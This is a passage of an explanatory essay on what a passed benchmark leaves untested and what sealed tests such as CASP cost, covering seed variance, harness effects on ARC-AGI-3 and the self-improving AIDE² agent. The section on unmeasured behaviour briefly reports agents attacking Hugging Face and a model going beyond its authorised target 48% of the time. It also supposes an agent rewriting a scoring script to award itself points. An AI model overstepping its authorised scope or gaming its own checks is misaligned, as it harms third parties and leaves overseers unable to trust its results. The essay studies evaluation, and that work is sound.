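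Researchers can also look for a shortcut with an ablation, in which they remove part of a system or its input and measure how performance changes. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how strongly a ligand binds to a protein, describes earlier work in which models given only the ligand or only the protein did as well as models given both. Its own ablation gave a similar result. Binding depends on how the ligand and protein fit together, so if a model does just as well with only one of them, its score probably doesn't come from assessing the fit.

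### Equal scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Two models can do equally well on a test and still behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification. Many models may satisfy the training objective equally well, and the objective does not determine which of them training will produce.

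Models trained by the same method can score almost identically on held-out data and very differently on data from another source. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model six times, from the same starting weights and on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They changed only the random seed, which mainly affected the order of the training examples. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. Choosing the model with the best held-out score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice.

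The random seed also changed which speakers got worse results. In another test collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and their rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. A researcher who had trained only one model would have reported a 95% interval about 1.76 points wide, because the usual calculation accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for the randomness of training.

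The effect was smaller when Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied recordings. They studied only one family of models, in English, and their six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A model with about four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice, but those figures come from only three runs.

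These results don't contradict the statistical guarantee for a sealed test, which covers one finished model on one kind of data. The audiobook score was accurate for each of the six models. But research papers usually make claims about a training method, and readers expect similar results when they train their own model. A single trained model that passes a test is little evidence that they will get them, especially if they use their model on different data.

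### Transfer beyond the tested setting

Researchers can test whether a method transfers by running the finished version on benchmarks that were not used to develop it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for AIDE², a system in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of a second agent, which works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm. The system keeps a new version of the second agent only if its solutions do better than the previous best on data hidden from that agent.

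In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the agent's average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The hidden data mattered, because about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible scores. But the system used the hidden grades to choose between versions, so 0.778 is a validation score.

The researchers therefore ran the starting agent and the final one on four outside benchmarks. They also ran the agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years. Higher scores are better throughout, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

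| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle contests) | 22 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 18 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 1 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

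The final agent beat the starting one on all four, and by more than three standard errors on the first three. This is good evidence that the improvements were not specific to the selection tasks. The final agent clearly beat the human-designed agent only in the programming contests. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences between them were about the size of the sampling error or smaller.

Only the weather task tests transfer to a new field, because the other three benchmarks involve the same kinds of work as the selection tasks. The final agent found nearly the same improvement there in all three of its runs, while the starting and human-designed agents each found a comparable one at most once. This is encouraging, but one task can't show how the agent would do in chemistry or economics. Success on more benchmarks wouldn't guarantee success in practice either, as Anthropic found when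 a method discovered by its agents made no measurable difference in production training.

A system that improves itself should also get better at making improvements, but that claim has to be tested separately. Srikanth and colleagues put an improved version of the agent from the middle of the run in charge of the rewriting, and compared it with the human-designed agent in the same role. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, which they call inconclusive. The agent had become better at the research tasks, but there is no evidence yet that it had become better at improving agents.

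### Which part earned the score

When a whole system passes a test, the result could be due to the model, the harness or one small setting. The final AIDE² agent had a new search strategy, shorter prompts and a memory for recurring errors. Shorter prompts use less of a fixed budget, so the agent could also take more steps. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components drive performance, and that some may be useless leftovers from earlier rewrites. Finding out would require an ablation for each component.

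A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% result cost about $26,000.

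Astra achieved its best scores in the two harnesses at different levels of reasoning effort. With effort at maximum in both, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%. With effort set to none, it raised the score by 61.5 points, from 35.2% to 96.7%. Going from none to maximum raised the score by 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the other, where there was almost no room for improvement. These scores therefore don't support a single way of dividing the credit between reasoning and harness, because the effect of each depends on the setting of the other.

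OpenAI had already complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its point is reasonable, since its own products use these settings.

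ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since comparisons between companies need a common interface. It now reports and labels both scores. The Standard score shows which company has the better model under equal conditions, though someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI's product would learn more from the other score. Mixing the two is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widespread comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

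### What the score never measured

Some claims about a method remain untested even if its score is accurate and everyone agrees on who deserves the credit.

A passed test does not show that the explanation given for a method is correct. The final AIDE² agent included a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule over the runs on the outside benchmarks, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose, because it lowered the candidates' scores without altering their order. The rule sounds sensible, so a report could easily have credited it with some of the improvement.

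A passed test also leaves causal claims untested. A model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than one that includes it. Suppose that raising a cause by one standard deviation raises the outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation. Leaving the cause out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the average squared error. Including it means estimating its effect from n observations, which adds about 1/n. With fewer than 100 observations, the model without the cause will usually predict better, so choosing models by their predictions would remove a real cause. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers often confuse explanation with prediction and assume that a model that explains well must also predict well.

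Accuracy scores also don't measure what else an agent does while it works. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a separate test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test covers one kind of side effect, and OpenAI ran it on its own models.

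Changing a scoring script can be a repair or an attack, and only someone who reads the code can tell which. One AIDE² task had a faulty scoring script that failed every test case if a single one crashed. The final agent's code included a patch that stopped this, which Srikanth and colleagues examined and describe as a genuine repair. The agent's grade would also have risen if it had changed the script to award itself extra points.

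A score can't show where the training data came from, or whether the developer had permission to use it. The origin of the data can also change what a score means. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* compared three programs on a collection of structures that overlapped with Boltz-2's training data, and Boltz-2 was the most accurate. On structures without close matches in the training data, all three did much worse and were about equally accurate, with Boltz-2 slightly behind. A reader needs the cut-off dates of the training data to interpret Boltz-2's lead in the first comparison.

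Finally, a test set may contain no examples of a rare kind of input. If one case in 10,000 is of that kind, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A model that fails every such case loses only 0.01 percentage points of true accuracy. Equally good models may also disagree most on rare inputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models trained with different seeds came to agree more reliably about frequent words than about infrequent ones.

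### When reliable prediction is enough

One could reply that many users don't care how a method works. A farmer can rely on an accurate weather forecast without knowing how the forecaster produced it. Philosophers called instrumentalists go further and treat scientific theories in general as tools for prediction.

The reply is right about some uses of the programs that Masters and colleagues criticised. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three such programs on one enzyme, with ligands unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its measured position in 92% of 489 cases, and the other two programs did so in 90% and 91%. DOCK3.7 did so in 80%, even though it was given a measured structure of the enzyme to fit each ligand into. A chemist working on this enzyme who will test the best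 candidates in the laboratory anyway has good reason to use AlphaFold3, because its predictions for this enzyme are usually accurate even though it may rely partly on memorised patterns.

That argument depends on new cases resembling the tested ones. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found, across 2,600 systems, that the accuracy of four programs was clearly related to how similar each system was to the training data. A chemist who moves to an unusual protein can't assume that the 92% still applies. It also helps if users discover errors quickly and can tolerate them. A laboratory that tests every candidate will notice when the predictions get worse, but a hospital that acts on a prediction may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

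People who want to know what would happen if they changed something need more than prediction. A protein designer may ask whether a mutation will destroy a binding site, and the four programs often got that kind of question wrong. *AlphaInterp* points out that if AlphaFold's predictions come mainly from matching patterns in the training data, the many design tools based on it may inherit the same limits. The problem is more serious when searching for new designs, because a search through thousands of unusual proteins will tend to pick those whose quality the program overestimates.

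The extra evidence someone needs therefore depends on how they plan to use the method. Ideally, before looking at that evidence, they should decide what result would count against the method.

| What a passed test leaves open | Extra evidence needed | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the method works in other settings | New domain: score the unchanged method on cases from a different source | Accuracy is much lower than on the original test |
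| Whether it works for the stated reason | Intervention: change the feature that should determine the answer | The answer stays the same, as it often did for Masters and colleagues |
| Whether a particular part earned the score | Ablation: remove or replace that part, keep the rest, and repeat with several seeds | The score hardly changes |
| Whether the training method is reliable, or one trained model was lucky | Replication: another team trains new models with new seeds and tests them on outside data | Results vary widely, as they did on Common Voice for Ginjala and colleagues |
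| Whether one thing causes another | Intervention: assign the suspected cause at random | The groups do not differ |
| Whether the method followed the rules and used permitted data | Code review, together with logs of data access | The code or logs show forbidden data or changes to the scoring |
| Whether the agent caused side effects | A separate test that counts unauthorised actions, with full records of each run | Such actions exceed a rate fixed in advance |
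| Whether the method handles rare inputs | A test set made up of rare cases | The error rate on those cases is too high for the intended use |

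## What these tests cost

Someone has to run a sealed test, hold back data that other people could use, wait for the answers, and build a replacement when the test stops working. Every further check on a method that has passed the test adds to this burden.

### Paying the custodian

CASP, the blind contest in predicting protein structures, costs little relative to what it has achieved, but it nearly ran out of money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave CASP's centre at the University of California, Davis, $638,990 for fiscal year 2024, according to the entry *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* in NIH RePORTER, the agency's grant database. The database lists the same amount for 2021. A round takes two years, so it costs about $1.28 million. In 2024, research groups tried 200 methods on 101 targets, so the round cost about $6,400 per method, or $12,700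 per target.

The full cost is much higher. *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*, one of that round's assessments, by Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf, acknowledges German and British research grants as well as NIH money. The laboratories also paid for their own measurements, and a single structure can take years. Even at one person-year each, the 101 target structures would represent about 100 years of work that CASP did not pay for.

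NIH supported CASP from 1994 to 2025, according to *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem*. By September 2024, the organisers called their funding "extremely tight" and did not expect to pay for outstanding competitors to attend the meeting. The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. That July, CASP's *Message Board* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind had made a one-time, unrestricted gift to support the contest until it found longer-term funding, but did not give the amount. CASP's web pages for 2026 credit the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the part of NIH that awarded the old grant, but the credit is in a standing footer and does not establish who paid for the 2026 round.

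DeepMind had entered and won CASP, so its gift creates a conflict of interest. A donor has little room to affect a score, because laboratories supply the answers and the assessors do not know which group made which model. CASP also spent 2026 looking for targets that DeepMind's AlphaFold3 gets wrong, which a donor trying to promote its own program would be unlikely to request.

Relying on one company's goodwill is a bigger problem. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. The company may now have less of a stake in the results, but it also has less reason to pay for another round. Competitors could share the cost instead. If the 110 groups that competed in 2024 split it equally, each would pay about $11,600, a trivial sum for a large company but a noticeable one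 for many university groups.

### Data that nobody can use yet

Withholding data from competitors leaves them less to learn from. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, ran a contest to predict how human cells respond when researchers silence a gene. According to the science journalist Maggie Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, competitors trained on the responses to silencing 150 genes, while another 50 genes were used for a live leaderboard and 100 for the final ranking. Half of an expensive dataset therefore went to testing. The loss is temporary if the custodian later publishes the answers, as CASP does, but it then needs new ones for the next test.

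Sealing data also makes discoveries less likely. Suppose a study is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. If the researchers explore half the data and seal the rest, the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 51% in each half and about 26% in both. Preregistering one analysis of the whole dataset would keep the chance at 80%. Researchers who already know what they want to test therefore need less data if they preregister than if they use a holdout. A holdout makes more sense when they need to look at some data before forming a hypothesis.

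Small sealed test sets give imprecise estimates of accuracy. If a system gets 60% of 200 items right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a measured 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from 53% to 67%.

Comparing two similar systems takes many more items. To have an 80% chance of telling a system with 60% accuracy from one with 62%, each must answer

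n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02²,

or about 9,300 items, if the two get separate samples. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The custodian would need about 18,600 items in all.

Giving both systems the same items at least halves the number needed. Only items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to distinguish them. About 3,900 items are enough if the systems disagree in this way on 20% of them, and about 2,000 if they disagree on 10%. Halving the difference to be detected still roughly quadruples the number needed, so tests become more expensive as the leading systems' scores get closer. At 20% disagreement, the 338 problems left in FrontierMath after its correction could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points.

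A large test set can still contain little information. In 2024, two drug companies gave CASP four sets of protein–ligand complexes, 228 in total, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 189 of them involved a single protein, autotaxin. A traditional program, AutoDock Vina, scored poorly overall mainly because it failed on one of the four sets. If success on one complex had a correlation of just 0.1 with success on another complex of the same protein, then by the standard adjustment for grouped items, the 228 complexes would estimate a program's average success about as precisely as 13 or 14 unrelated ones.

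Some kinds of answer are so rare that no budget would produce many of them quickly. CASP's last three rounds included only 15 membrane proteins or segments of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that programs did as well on these as on other proteins, but they caution that the number is small. At five per round, with a round every two years, collecting 200 would take 80 years.

### Waiting for the answers

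In 2026, CASP released its first targets in the week of 27 April and scheduled the results for 29 November. A group whose server replied to the first targets within three days had to wait about seven months for its score, and a group that submitted on the last day, 11 September, had to wait 11 weeks. A team that finished its program a week after that deadline would have to enter the next round and, if the calendar stays the same, would get its results after more than two years. The organisers' journal overview of the 2024 round appeared 11 months after the meeting.

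Other contests are quicker. CAMEO's tests are weekly, and CAPRI, the contest for protein complexes, announces a new round about every six months, according to *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*. CASP has also followed up between its own rounds. After the poor RNA results at its December 2024 meeting, it helped set up an RNA contest on Kaggle, with code due by 29 May 2025.

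The laboratories that supply the answers also can't publish a structure until groups have finished predicting it, and a rival might publish a similar one first. Some RNA structures now take so little time to measure that CASP planned to shorten the prediction period for them in 2026. A shorter period reduces the risk for the laboratory but gives the prediction groups less time to work.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. An eight-week review would add about 4% to the length of a four-year clinical trial. In the same eight weeks, an AI agent that needs 15 minutes per experiment could run more than 5,000 experiments one after another. An agent can work on other questions while it waits, so the delay matters most when the next experiment depends on the last result. For such work, it is more practical to register the whole sequence in advance,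 including the rule for choosing each next step.

### Replacing a worn-out test

A test needs replacing when its answers have leaked, when competitors have adapted to its scores, or when the best systems get nearly everything right. CASP gets new answers every round, so its main problem is that most single proteins have become too easy to predict. CASP acknowledges that concentrating on difficult targets makes good sets of them harder to obtain.

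A custodian that writes its own questions has to pay for new ones. Suppose specialists charge $100 an hour, and one takes ten hours to write a hard problem while a second takes five hours to solve it independently. Each problem then costs $1,500, and 350 of them cost $525,000, more than four-fifths of CASP's yearly grant. A third of this pays for the independent solutions. A correction to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, which is a strong argument against skipping the independent solutions to save money.

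Human baselines add to the cost. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten people try each of its 135 ARC-AGI-3 games, for a total of 1,350 first attempts. If each attempt took half an hour and cost $15, the total would be about $20,000. The cost is this low because the games require no special knowledge. Having one specialist attempt each of FrontierMath's 338 problems, at five hours per problem and $100 an hour, would cost $169,000 and would still measure only one person's performance on each problem.

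Software can generate new questions at almost no cost, but developers can then generate similar ones for training. ARC Prize believes developers did this with its earlier puzzles.

The cost per score also depends on how many trustworthy scores the test produces. A $525,000 test that produces 500 costs $1,050 per score, but if the questions leak after ten, each score has cost $52,500. Spending more on security can therefore be cheaper than writing more questions.

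### Cheap candidates, scarce answers

AI agents greatly reduce the work of producing something to test, but most of them do nothing to reduce the work of checking whether it is right. This imbalance was already visible at CASP. The 2018 round received 57,000 submissions from roughly 100 groups, and the 2024 round received more than 128,000 from 110. The number of targets did not grow to match, with 101 in 2024 against an average of about 81 per round since the contest began.

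In 2024, the MassiveFold team supplied thousands of ready-made models. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, these helped some of the weaker groups but generally did not bring the predictions closer to the measured structures.

Analysis by AI agents can now cost far less than a blind assessment such as CASP. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 statistical models for $1.68. CASP's grant spends $12,700 per target, which would pay for about 7,500 such runs, or 750,000 models. Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which nine agents developed training methods, cost $18,000, about as much as ten days of CASP's grant. These are different kinds of work, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale.

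The amount of test data needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. If agents propose 10,000 methods for the same task, one sealed test can score them all. With 1,000 items, the margin of error is 4.3 points for a single method and 8.0 points if it must cover all 10,000 at once. About 3,500 items would bring the larger margin back to 4.3. These margins hold only if all the methods are complete before anyone sees a score.

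Test data runs out much faster when agents produce many separate claims that must each be checked against their own answers. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and a test on fresh data passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The test will pass 80 true claims and 45 false ones. A second test of these 125, also on fresh data, will leave 64 true claims and about two false ones. The two rounds take 1,125 tests, or about 18 for each true claim that passes both. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are true, that rises to about 165. An agent that proposes ten times as many weak ideas can use up ten times as much data without discovering anything more.

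Agents can sometimes make the answers cheaper as well. Another agent can repeat an experiment that trains a machine-learning model or runs a simulation, and the main cost is computing. Someone other than the first agent's operator still has to control that run. But researchers have to wait five years to learn a patient's health in five years, and a laboratory has to measure a protein before anyone knows its shape. In those fields, the supply of new answers will limit how much agent research anyone can check.

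### Sealed test or expert review?

Expert review of a method usually costs less than building a test for that method alone. If a careful review takes a specialist three days at $100 an hour, it costs $2,400, compared with $6,400 per method at CASP. But once the test answers exist, scoring another method costs very little, while reviewing one still takes three days. Reviewing all 1,601 methods that agents proposed in Anthropic's August 2026 study would take one specialist about 20 years.

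Let F be the cost of building a test, c the cost of scoring one method on it and r the cost of one review. The test becomes cheaper after

k = F / (r − c)

methods. With F at $525,000, c at $100 and r at $2,400, that is about 228 methods. If the custodian can withhold records that an organisation already collects, F may be only $5,000, and the test is cheaper from the third method onwards. A test that leaks before reaching its break-even point would have been more expensive than reviewing every method.

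Sealed tests are therefore the cheaper choice when many methods attempt the same task and the answers are a by-product of other work. Examples include protein structures, weather records and new waves of a long-running survey. A review may also end up costing more in these cases, because experts can remain enthusiastic about a bad idea for a long time. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Chen that protein researchers would have spent years on some approaches if the contest had not shown that they were duds.

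Review is cheaper for a single study with its own question, especially if new data would be expensive. Repeating one of the heart and lung trials that Kaplan and Irvin examined would be expensive, since each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Comparing a trial's report with its registered plan took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours, or at most $700 at the same hourly rate. This comparison can show that the authors changed the outcome measure, though not that the drug works, and it is cheap enough for a journal to do for every trial it publishes.

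Conceptual work usually has no answer to withhold, so review is the only option. When a claim is about events decades away, experts have to judge the argument now, though recording a forecast at the same time takes almost no effort.

Review can also save test data by removing weak claims before anyone tests them. If reviewers discarded 90% of the false claims in the example of 1,000 claims, of which only 10 are true, and mistakenly discarded one true claim, the number of tests per confirmed discovery would fall from about 165 to 21. But reviewing 1,000 claims for three days each would cost $2.4 million, which is worthwhile only if each test costs more than about $2,600 or if a much quicker review works nearly as well. The experts in the study by Miao and colleagues passed most of the biased analyses they read, so anyone who relies on review to screen claims should occasionally test random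 samples of both the rejected claims and those that passed.
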